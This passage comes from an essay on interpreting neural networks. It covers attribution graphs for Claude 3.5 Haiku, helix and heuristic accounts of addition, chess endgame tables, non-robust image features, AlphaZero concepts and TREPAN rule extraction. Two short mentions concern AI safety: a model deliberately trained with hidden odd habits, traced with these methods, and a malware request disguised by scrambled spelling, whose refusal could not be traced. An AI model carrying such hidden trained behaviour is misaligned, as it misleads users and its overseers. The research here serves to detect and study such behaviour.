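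The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the method, explains why the network needs something like this. Suppose one unit fired for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The contributions of the two numbers would then add up to more than zero in each case. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of their totals must also be above zero, and the unit would fire for a pair that doesn't make 5. This means that no unit taking its input straight from the two numbers can fire for every pair that makes 5 and no other pair. The network needs an intermediate step, such as recognising particular pairs of digits. The staircase light needed two hidden units for the same reason, because a single unit that fires when either switch is up alone must also fire when both are up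 or when neither is.

To check the two paths, the researchers suppressed groups of features inside Haiku and observed its answers. When they suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a second number ending in 9 should have given 92 (from 6 + 6), but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise readers not to make too much of such exact numbers. The separation of the two paths is better established, since suppressing the last-digit features left the estimate of size mostly intact, and vice versa.

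The feature for 6 and 9 also fires in texts with no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period began at minute 6, and the earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature fired as the model predicted that the period would end at minute 45. It also fired in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The journal began around 1960, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. These examples make the label much more convincing than if the feature had fired only on "36+59=".

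### Two descriptions of the same networks

Two other teams studied addition in open language models. Both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which have 6 and 6.9 billion weights, but the two teams described the addition differently.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, also found circles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. In these models, the activations for numbers form what they call a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with four circles. Position along the line shows how large the number is, and the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle that repeats every 10, for example, gives the last digit. Nine values are enough to specify a point on this helix, whereas GPT-J has 4,096 values for each token at each layer.

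To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then overwrote the activations for that number with the ones the helix predicts for the right number. If the helix contained what the model uses, the score of the right answer should rise. It rose by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 when they pasted in the real activations, 6.13 with a general-purpose summary of the same size, and 3.09 with a polynomial curve. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the general-purpose summary did better than the helix, so the helix probably leaves out some of the structure that numbers have in these models.

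Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add by the same "Clock" method as Nanda's small network. In GPT-J, one group of layers builds the helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. But they could not find the step that combines the two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities. They also note that even one-layer networks sometimes do modular addition by a different method, called the "Pizza" algorithm.

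In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied what makes individual units fire in four models, the largest of which was Llama3-70B. When Llama3-8B works out 226 − 68, one unit fires because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other units respond to other patterns. The answer 158 ends up with the highest score because many units each raise its score a little. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb that no single procedure ties together.

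They first identified the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic. The model kept 96 per cent of its performance when everything else was fixed at its average value. They then matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to a rule of thumb. They counted a match when the problems that activated a unit most overlapped by more than 60 per cent with the problems that the rule covers, so a rule can be wrong about many of the problems that activate its unit.

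Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary. A unit that fires for sums ending in 5 fires at 5, 15, 25 and so on. One person may call this a rule of thumb, and another may call it a wave that repeats every 10. Ameisen and colleagues see their results in Haiku as broadly consistent with both descriptions. But they think the wave description is incomplete, because it does not capture some important features that respond to sums starting with particular digits, such as 9 or 95.

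The descriptions also differ in how easy they are to use. The clock method takes a sentence or two to explain, but when Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important units with values from their own formulas, the model kept only about 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real values. Each rule of thumb is clear enough, but subtraction alone involves thousands of them. A shorter account is less accurate here, as we would expect from Rao's theorem if these models contain no short exact method.

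### Tracing one answer from Dallas to Austin

The method behind the Haiku study is meant to work for any prompt, and a geography question illustrates it better than an arithmetic problem. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training data.

Lindsey and colleagues began by building a more readable substitute for part of Haiku, which they call a replacement model. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and layers of hidden units, which process the information at each token. The replacement model uses 30 million features in place of the hidden units. The researchers trained it to reproduce the hidden units' output while keeping as few features active as possible, and on average about 235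 were active for each token. If Haiku's concepts are in superposition, a much larger set of rarely active features can represent each concept separately. The researchers worked out what a feature represents by reading the texts in which it was most active.

The stand-in is imperfect. Its reconstruction of Haiku's activations had a normalised error of 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues measured fidelity on a smaller model with 18 layers, where a stand-in with 10 million features produced the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases, after they had excluded the easy ones. To study a particular prompt, they add the stand-in's errors back in as "error nodes", so that its output on that prompt exactly matches the original's. But nobody can interpret an error node or trace where it came from.

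They also hold the attention patterns fixed. They record how much information Haiku moved from each token to each other token on this prompt, and treat those amounts as given. After that, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

A feature's total input is the sum of these influences, as in the lender's toy network. The researchers draw every feature as a point and every influence as an arrow, and call the result an attribution graph.

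Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. A program removes those that contribute little to the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the points and lowers the share of behaviour explained by 20 per cent. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so a person then groups features that do similar work. In the Dallas graph, several features relate to Texas, including one that normally fires in texts about the state's laws and government. The differences between them do not matter for this prompt, so the person puts them all in one group called "Texas". The researchers tried automatic grouping methods, but none was good enough.

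The final diagram has an arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to "say a capital", and both paths lead to "say Austin". Another arrow goes directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". According to the diagram, the model both works out the answer in two steps and takes a shortcut.

This is only a hypothesis about Haiku, because the graph describes the stand-in. In the last stage, after settling the labels and groups, the researchers test it by intervening in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku produce words that were not capitals. In the most telling test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt,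 suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Unlike a printout of the weights, the swap gives a short statement of what made the difference to the answer. This result would be hard to get if the model had simply memorised a sentence about Dallas and Austin. However, the researchers sometimes had to push features well beyond their normal strength. Replacing Texas with a place that is not an American state took a larger push, and in another experiment, on antonyms, they had to activate features at six times their usual level. Interventions this large show that a feature can control the answer, but they are weaker evidence of how much it contributes when the model runs normally.

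A trace can also uncover a cause that nobody would accept as a reason. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that had been deliberately trained to have odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. When asked for the best soup ingredient, it answered "Chocolate". Much of the push towards that answer came from features that normally fire for herbs and other ingredients in recipes without chocolate. Training seems to have linked those features directly to the word "chocolate".

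### What the traces leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, they describe only a small fraction of the mechanism. They chose which cases to publish, and they call these a biased sample. One was a medical question with textbook symptoms and an obvious diagnosis, which they offer as a proof of concept. The results show that researchers can sometimes trace an answer, but they give little idea of how often this would work for decisions that weren't chosen for being easy to trace.

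Some of the failures follow from the method's design. It takes attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model moved information from one place to another. For example, Haiku can choose "(B) 1945" in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because a feature for the correct option was active at B, but it doesn't show the most important step, how the model determined that B was correct.

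Error nodes can also hide the part of a computation that researchers want to explain. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, it refused, but nearly all the points on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back through them. In addition, the graphs show only active features, though an answer may depend on an inactive one. Haiku has features for "can't answer the question" that are on by default and that familiar names switch off. Explaining why it invented an answer requires finding out why those features were off, but a graph does not include them unless a researcher already suspects they matter.

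The features may also not be the right pieces. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active for all of them. They found none, because the replacement model had divided "say 'during'" into narrower features that each covered some of the prompts. Larger replacement models divided such concepts more finely. A narrow feature can also take over some of the cases a broader one would cover, which may leave a feature for, say, American cities other than New York and Los Angeles. The features a researcher finds therefore depend partly on how many the replacement model has room for. A bigger model captures more of the computation but breaks it into pieces that are often too specific to be useful.

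Labels can be wrong too. In the addition study, the researchers could check each feature against all 10,000 problems, and found they had mislabelled several. For instance, they had thought the feature for 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5. They worry that such mistakes are much more common for subjects like refusals, which have no complete list of cases to check against.

If Cammarata is right that ordinary units are already fairly clean, researchers may not need a replacement model and could avoid some of these problems. But when Ameisen and colleagues compared the two approaches, their features scored better than the model's own units on every measure, even when they counted only each unit's strongest activations. They judged readability partly by automatic scores from language models, and a different way of describing units might change the result.

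A trained person can usually identify the main mechanism in a good graph within an hour or two, though checking it by intervention can take longer. That is practical for a researcher who wants to understand one puzzling answer, but not for a bank with thousands of applicants. Lindsey and colleagues say the most consistent finding of their work is how complex the mechanism is, even for simple prompts. They think only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe it faithfully.

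### When more than one explanation fits

A more basic objection is that even when researchers find an explanation, others may also fit the evidence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests two common ways of explaining a network. Some researchers isolate a part that reproduces the behaviour and then ask what it computes. Others start with a candidate procedure and search the activations for places where the network might carry it out. Both approaches gave several answers for the same network. Different parts could reproduce its behaviour, one part could have several interpretations, and several procedures passed the causal tests. A single procedure could also match more than one place in the network.

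The staircase light shows how this can happen even when somebody knows every weight. Suppose the light is on when the output, h₁ − 2h₂, is above zero. One person may claim that h₁ counts the raised switches. Another may claim that h₁ only detects whether at least one switch is up, and that the light is on when h₁ detects this and h₂ does not detect that both are up. Both explanations correctly predict the light for all four positions of the switches.

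Both explanations also pass the intervention test. With both switches up, forcing h₂ to 0 changes the output to 2, so the light goes on, as both predict. Their predictions about the light agree for every combination of values that h₁ and h₂ normally take. The output's exact value distinguishes them, because only the explanation that h₁ counts the switches that are up can account for an output of 2 rather than 1.

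Researchers can better distinguish between explanations when they measure an intervention's effects more finely. Ameisen and colleagues describe their checks as very coarse. They usually changed whole groups of features at once and looked at whether other features went up or down, and they chose the layer where the change had the most effect. When they compared the stand-in model with the original more strictly, the two responded similarly one layer after a change but diverged quickly over later layers.

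One pragmatic reply is that an explanation only has to let people predict or control what the network does, so if two explanations do this equally well, either is acceptable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses this position, along with a proposal to check explanations against several criteria. The pragmatic view is reasonable for the staircase light, where either account tells people how to switch it on. It works less well for the refused borrower. Suppose one account attributes the refusal to her debts and another to her postcode, which was correlated with heavy debts among past applicants. The two accounts could agree on nearly everyone in the lender's files and still disagree about her, and she has good reason to care which is true.

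Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a stronger defence. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that the question of how well a proposed explanation fits the model is well defined. They want explanations to describe causes inside the model and to make claims that a test could refute. These requirements give researchers a way to reject bad explanations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) points out why this matters: it is hard to distinguish an accurate account from a story that people have imposed on a network. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true.

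The kind of replacement model used for Haiku may also misrepresent the network's steps. Its features can write to all later layers, which keeps the graphs short. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* reports a one-week project that tested such a replacement on a toy network whose real steps the researchers knew. The replacement turned a chain of several steps into a set of single steps that produced the same behaviour, and the training pressure to use few features encouraged this. The evidence that this also happens in real language models is preliminary, but Ameisen and colleagues give a similar example. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a replacement built separately for each layer had a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, and theirs reduced it to features in the first layer.

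In the Dallas case, this tendency would have removed the "Texas" step and connected "Dallas" directly to "Austin". The "Texas" step appeared anyway, and the swap to California confirmed its role in Haiku, so that part of the explanation looks sound. The direct connection is more doubtful, because the replacement model might have produced it by itself. A graph with no middle step is weak evidence that the original model has none.

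### Beyond Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues found that larger replacement models were more accurate and easier to interpret than smaller ones in both language models they studied. The features in Haiku were also often richer than those in the 18-layer model. These results don't establish that the method will work as well on larger language models, because a more capable model may also have more mechanisms to trace. Cammarata's audit covered a large recent model, but its main estimate was about single units, not how they combine to produce an answer.

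Anthropic does not publish Haiku's weights, so other researchers cannot repeat the study on the same model and have turned to open models instead. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an attempt to reproduce the method for one simple behaviour. *The Residual Stream*, a newsletter from the online interpretability research platform Neuronpedia, announces free software for making attribution graphs, with ready-made replacement models for Gemma and for Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights. Anyone can now use these tools to trace an answer and check the result by intervention, but only in models far smaller than the best commercial ones.

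## Could the steps rest on patterns for which people have no concept?

Researchers could follow Claude 3.5 Haiku's steps from "Dallas" to "Austin" because its features matched things people already had words for, such as Texas. A network might base a decision on a pattern that nobody has a concept of. An accurate record of its steps could then be short enough to read and still not help anyone understand the decision. Chess players had this problem in the 1970s with a program whose steps could be printed on one line.

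### A table of perfect moves

Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories wrote the program to play a single chess ending, king and queen against king and rook. The program looked up each move in an endgame table, a list of about four million positions with the best move for each, and contained no strategy. To build the table, Thompson had a computer work backwards from finished games. The computer marked the positions in which one side could win at once, then the positions from which the other side could not avoid those, and so on until it had dealt with every position.

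The side with the queen can force a win from all but a few special positions, and masters could ordinarily do so against any human opponent. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Thompson invited two masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to try it against the table. *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) reports that neither could win in many attempts, although every position they faced was winning. The program kept moving its rook away from its king. Players learn never to do this, because the rook seems to need the king's protection, but the table contained narrow ways of making it work. When Berliner and Day asked about the strategy behind these moves, Thompson could only answer, "It's in the table."

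The program could have given a slightly better answer by printing, truthfully, that no other move would have held out longer. But the same sentence would have explained every move it made, and reading it would not have helped a player with the next position.

ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* gives some evidence that the table's play rested on ideas that people could grasp but that Berliner and Day had not yet worked out. Peter Leko, then 14 and a guest of the author, once failed to win with the queen against the computer. The next morning he said he had worked out the strategy in his head while lying in bed, and he proved it by playing flawlessly. Leko later played for the world championship, so most people would need longer than a night to find the strategy.

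Other endings are harder. A. J. Roycroft, a leading scholar of endgames, studied the ending of two bishops against a knight, for which Thompson had also computed a table. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports that he had achieved only partial mastery when researchers tested him afterwards. The researchers then moved on to two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest winning lines from the table and asked them to divide it into phases of play. Three replied, and all three asked that nobody use their comments publicly. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the problem had awed the other ten, though they may have had other reasons for not replying.

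Partial mastery can still be useful. At a tournament in Linares in 1992, Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game that could lead to the ending Roycroft had studied. Timman prepared with published computer analysis of that ending and won. *A Database as a Second* describes the game and says the tables had otherwise done little to change how grandmasters played.

### The human window

Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher at Edinburgh, thought the problem was how the program divided its work between memory and calculation. Thompson's table uses a lot of memory and almost no calculation. Another program could play the same ending with almost no memory, by using the rules of chess to follow every sequence of moves to the end of the game. To explain a move, this program could print its entire analysis, which might contain a million positions.

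Michie and Johnston call the table too shallow because it gives people too little to go on, and the exhaustive search too deep because it gives them too much. They estimate that a person can hold about seven items in short-term memory and make about 18 mental discriminations a second. At that speed, going through a million positions would take more than 15 hours, even with only one discrimination per position.

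Michie's "human window" is the range between these extremes, where a program needs no more memory or calculation than people can manage. Van Emden and Vellino explain in *From Chinese Room to Human Window* that people must be able both to understand such a program and to carry it out. People can understand a program that calculates from the rules of chess to the end of the game, but they can't do that calculation in their heads. If the table were printed like a telephone directory, they could follow its instructions without understanding them. A program inside the window might divide the ending into smaller games, each with a goal such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and look only a few moves ahead in each.

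A large neural network meets neither requirement. Researchers try to bring part of the network into the window by finding features, as they did with Haiku.

Van Emden and Vellino describe a steel mill where the company Hoogovens automated a line of rollers that pressed hot slabs into sheets in the 1970s. The speeds had to be exactly right because a stoppage was extremely costly, so the company kept its human operators as supervisors who could override the computer. But the operators could not make sense of what the line was doing. At first they were tempted to step in when the computer was controlling it more accurately than they could. After they learned to stand back, they failed to step in when they were needed.

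Michie wanted designers to give up some performance to avoid this, because computers, unlike people, keep getting cheaper. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (Michie, 1982), he added intelligibility to the user as a goal for machine learning, alongside accuracy, quantity, cost and speed. Van Emden and Vellino argue that designers may not have to give up any performance. The table wastes memory and the exhaustive search wastes calculation, so a program with a few good concepts could be cheaper than either. They admit that this only works in an idealised market, because even the cheapest real computers can hold the whole table for queen against rook.

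### Getting rules out of a table

If a table contains regularities, a computer may be able to find them and state them as rules. Tim Niblett and Alen Shapiro tried this at Edinburgh with a table of 98,304 entries for the chess endgame of king and pawn against king. They ran parts of it through a program called ID3, which takes cases described by the same list of attributes and builds a decision tree that sorts them. Their tree needed six main questions to separate lost positions from drawn ones, with a smaller tree behind each question. Chess experts found that the tree made excellent sense.

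Shapiro next worked on an ending in which a pawn one step from promotion faces a rook. Michie and Johnston considered this ending far too complex for a master to codify unaided. Shapiro and the chess master Danny Kopec chose 35 attributes, such as "The White King is on an edge", and the program produced nine rules. According to the top rule, White wins if White can safely capture the rook, or if none of three obstacles is present. One obstacle is a black piece controlling the square where the pawn would become a queen.

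So people can sometimes get a usable account out of data that no one could read. But the rules were readable partly because Shapiro and Kopec had chosen the 35 attributes in them. ID3 could combine these attributes in ways no master had thought of, but it could not add new ones. If the outcome had depended on something that neither man had a word for, the tree would have been wrong in places or would have needed a great many branches to compensate. Michie and Hayes-Michie recognised this limit and wanted to automate the choice of concepts too. They reported good progress with two programs by Stephen Muggleton.

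### Patterns in photographs that people cannot see

The problem is sharper for image classifiers, the networks that sort pictures into classes. Someone can often change a photograph of a cat so slightly that people don't notice, yet the network then classifies it as a dog. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example, and for years many of them took it as a sign that something in the network had gone wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the network is often responding to real patterns in the data.

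An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that 1,000 pixels are each brighter in photographs of cats than in photographs of dogs, by an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too small a difference for anyone to see. Each pixel also varies at random by about 0.1 between photographs, independently of the others. Judging by one pixel would give the right answer about 52 per cent of the time. But the total brightness of all 1,000 pixels differs by an average of 10 between cats and dogs, and varies at random by only about 3.2. A network that adds up the pixels and compares the total with the midpoint between the two averages would be right about 94 per cent of the time.

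Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. Let y be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

so that it tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an opponent may first make a small change to every image, choosing whichever change does the most damage. In the invented example, f is the total brightness minus the halfway point, and the average is 5. An opponent who darkens every pixel in the cats by 0.01 and brightens every pixel in the dogs by the same amount moves each total by 10, so the average falls to −5. The feature is useful but not robust.

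To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked mislabelled. For each image, they chose a new label at random and changed the image slightly until a trained network gave it that label. A photograph labelled "cat" might still show a dog to a person. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

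On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, the fresh network got 63.3 per cent right. Guessing would score 10 per cent, and a normally trained network scored 95.3. In a harder version, every class received the label of another fixed class, so all the dogs might be labelled "frog". A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call ordinary dogs frogs and get almost nothing right. The fresh network still scored 43.7 per cent, so it must have learned mainly from the faint changes. These changes must therefore resemble something that distinguishes the classes in ordinary photographs.

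They also made the opposite kind of training set, which kept the robust features and removed the others as far as possible. A network trained on it in the ordinary way resisted adversarial changes fairly well. This supports the view that the weakness comes from the data as well as the network.

Given these results, pointing to the ears and whiskers may not fully explain why a network labeled a picture "cat". The network may have relied on those features, on a pattern spread thinly over the whole picture, or on both. An explanation that mentions only what people can see could be easy to understand and still leave out the main cause.

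Ilyas and colleagues describe the non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but a feature can be brittle and still be comprehensible. The brightness pattern above is brittle, and nobody could see it, but it takes only a sentence or two to explain. People can't see ultraviolet light either, yet they have a concept of it. The experiment shows that networks use patterns people don't perceive. Whether people could understand those patterns depends on what the patterns are.

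### Real properties or artefacts?

The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether these patterns are properties of the things in the photographs or artefacts of how networks process them. He allowed that artefacts could be useful. A lens flare, for example, comes from the camera rather than the scene, but someone who knows how flares arise can use one to work out where the sun was. If the networks' patterns are like this, people would need a theory of how they arise before they could use them.

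Later research suggests that there are several kinds of these patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A network may respond to a tiny detail that nearly always appears with a nose, so a small change to that detail is enough to mislead it. This would explain why adversarial changes made using robust networks, which rely more on recognisable shapes, are better at fooling other networks. If this is right, people have a concept of the whole but have never needed one for the detail, though they could probably learn one.

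*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) gives reason to doubt that non-robust patterns are as useful as ordinary ones. If they were, they should also help networks that learn in other ways. The study tested this with methods that learn from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Non-robust patterns were of little use there, whereas robust and natural features carried over well. The non-robust patterns seem to be shortcuts that work for one kind of training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) identifies a separate category, "adversarial bugs", which do not directly use any feature in the data. These are flaws in one set of weights, and the network might not have them if it were trained again.

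Buckner's question matters a great deal to a scientist who hopes to learn about cats from a cat classifier, but less to someone who wants to know why a network made a decision. A blind spot, or a shortcut such as the typeface on past defaulters' forms, can cause a decision just as a real property can. An unfamiliar pattern may therefore be worth learning or a reason to distrust the network, and nobody can tell which without finding out what the pattern is.

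### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People have learned some of a network's unfamiliar patterns. AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess by learning only from games against itself. Researchers had already found many familiar chess concepts in its activations. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; also published in PNAS in 2025) looked for concepts that human players did not have.

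They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations. Before it moves, AlphaZero examines many possible continuations. The researchers took the activations, z, from positions along the continuation it preferred and from positions along others it had rejected. They then searched for a list of weights, v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, for which

v · z (preferred) > v · z (rejected)

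where v · z means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. A v that satisfies this picks out something that is present when AlphaZero likes where the game is going and is weaker when it doesn't. So far, though, it is only a list of numbers.

The researchers used two tests to reduce the number of candidates. First, they tested whether a concept could be taught by training a weaker version of the network on positions that showed it strongly. They kept the concept if the weaker network then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions of the same type. Second, they tested whether the concept was new. They kept it if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce v better than patterns from human games could.

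Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the concepts without any help. Next they saw AlphaZero's moves for those positions. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, and all four did better than at the start. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but can grasp.

That conclusion is reasonable for the concepts they tested, but it doesn't follow for the rest, because the first filter had removed any concept that another network could not learn from examples. Four players are also too few to estimate how large the improvement usually is. Some of it may have come from practice or luck, and ruling this out would take a comparison group who solved the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The result is also weak evidence about ordinary players, who know far less about chess.

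The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, without being given a definition. Michie and Hayes-Michie observed that human experts are confident they can state the rules they follow, but are usually wrong when the skill is complex. Experts likewise teach apprentices mostly through a carefully ordered series of examples. A grandmaster who has picked up one of AlphaZero's concepts may therefore be able to use it but unable to explain it to anyone else. Examples can still explain a move to a grandmaster, but they would be much less useful to a borrower, who wants an answer rather than a course of training.

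### When a correct rule makes people worse

A written rule ought to be easier to pass on than a set of examples. In 1988 Michie proposed a standard for machine learning that he called "ultra-strong". The system must teach people what it has learned well enough that they do better than they would by studying the same data on their own.

Muggleton and colleagues reported in 2018 that a system had met this standard. It learned logical rules of the form "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y". Participants in the study could not work out a relation of this kind from examples alone, but they could apply it correctly once they saw the rule the system had learned.

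*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) looked for the opposite result as well. It measures the effect of a learned rule by subtraction:

effect = people's comprehension with the rule − their comprehension without it

A machine's rule is beneficial if it improves people's comprehension, measured by how well they perform the task, and harmful if it reduces it. In trials with simple two-person games, some people learned to play with the help of a machine's rules and others learned alone. Some rules made people play significantly better than those who had learned alone. Others made them play significantly worse, although the machine could use those rules to play.

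The proposed reason is a "cognitive window" with two limits, similar to Michie's. The rule must be simple enough for a person to learn, and applying it must take less mental effort than the method they would otherwise use. Someone playing noughts and crosses can see at a glance that one more cross will complete a row. A formal rule for finding that square doesn't help them, and applying it takes attention away from the rest of the board.

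In the trials, people who received a true, complete and readable rule did worse than people who received nothing. However, the trials measured whether people could do the machine's task themselves, and a refused borrower doesn't want to learn how to score loans. Experiments on explanations for everyday decisions are closer to her situation.

### Words for what machines notice

If a useful pattern has no name, people could give it one, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and they treat understanding a network as a communication problem. New words could teach machines exactly what people mean and let people refer to what machines have learned. A good word should be general enough to reuse in other contexts but specific enough to be informative. The Haiku study shows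 why this balance is hard to get right, since its larger replacement models kept dividing a concept like "say 'during'" into narrower features that were less and less useful to name.

Hewitt and colleagues added two new words to a language model. One let them control the length of its responses, and the other made its responses more varied when they asked it the same thing repeatedly. To add each word, they gave the model a new token and trained the list of numbers that represents it, leaving the model's other weights unchanged.

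Both words stand for ideas that people already had. The tests therefore support the first half of the proposal, in which people teach a concept to a machine. They are not evidence that a person can learn an unfamiliar machine concept by being given a word for it. The AlphaZero study comes closer, but there people learned from examples, and a name would have been at most a convenient label. In a follow-up on new words later in 2025, researchers asked a model to describe what a new word meant. It sometimes offered ordinary words that people saw as unrelated but that had a similar effect on its behaviour. A model may therefore use an English word in its description differently from how a reader understands it.

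Some patterns may not need new words. If Cammarata is right about the cat-and-car unit, people could always have described what it detects in familiar terms. Similarly, the network's method for modular addition did not look like addition until researchers recognised the trigonometry in it. In both cases people already had the concept but had not thought to apply it there. This makes it hard to show that any pattern is beyond human concepts, since people may fail to understand it only because nobody has yet tried the right concept.

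## Can a learning system be made readable from the start?

Niblett and Shapiro turned tables of chess positions into decision trees that experts could read. Similarly, a lender could build a small set of rules that gives nearly the same outputs as its neural network. Or it could train a model whose own steps are meant to be readable, so that they don't need to be translated afterwards.

### Copying a network into a small tree

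*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presents TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree from a network without looking at its weights. TREPAN uses the network as an oracle, a source that returns an answer to any query. The resulting tree is small but does not always match the network's answers, whereas Aytekin's exact translation can require quintillions of branches.

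Suppose the lender applies TREPAN to its loan network. The program first runs the network on old applications and labels each one with the network's decision, right or wrong. It then splits the applications using the question that best separates approvals from refusals. Each question leaves fewer cases on each branch, so ordinary tree-building programs soon run short of data, but TREPAN can create more. For a branch of applicants with heavy debts and no missed payments, it invents applicants who fit that description, runs the network on them and uses the results to choose the next question. In Craven and Shavlik's tests, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question.

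To decide which branch to work on next, TREPAN calculates

priority = share of cases that reach the branch × (1 − fidelity on the branch)

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the tree and the network give the same output. A branch that 40 per cent of applicants reach, with 95 per cent fidelity, has a priority of 0.02. A branch that 10 per cent reach, with 70 per cent fidelity, has a priority of 0.03, so TREPAN works on it first. TREPAN stops when each branch very probably contains only one kind of decision, or when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in the tests.

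A question in a decision tree can take the form "Are at least two of these true: low income, heavy debt, a missed payment?" This suits networks, in which several weak signals can add up to a decision. A tree that tested one fact at a time would need several questions to express the same thing.

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks and measured the results on cases they had kept out of training. The figures are percentages.

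| Task | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary tree | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | Fidelity of TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Finding where genes start in DNA | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Finding DNA that codes for proteins | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Telling politicians' parties from their votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

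TREPAN's trees averaged between 9 and 12 questions. On the protein task, C4.5, a standard program that builds a tree directly from the data, produced one with 155 questions. The networks TREPAN imitated were small, with at most 40 hidden units, so we can't tell from these results how well a 15-question tree would imitate a large network.

### What 95 per cent fidelity leaves unexplained

At 95 per cent fidelity, the rules give a different outcome from the network in 50 of every 1,000 decisions. These mismatches may not be spread evenly. If the network refuses 100 of the 1,000 applicants, all 50 mismatches could be among those refusals, and half of the refused applicants would then receive an explanation of why they were approved. A tree that approved everyone would have 90 per cent fidelity here, so a lender that reports fidelity ought to report it separately for refusals.

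The other 950 decisions may be a problem too, because fidelity compares only outputs, and the tree can reach the same refusal from different facts. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives an example from American courts, where judges use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS's scores. That model used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model could predict the scores well and still be wrong about what produced them.

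TREPAN's invented cases may also cause errors. The program draws each fact about a case separately from the values in the training data, so some questions in its tree may reflect how the network treats people who could not exist.

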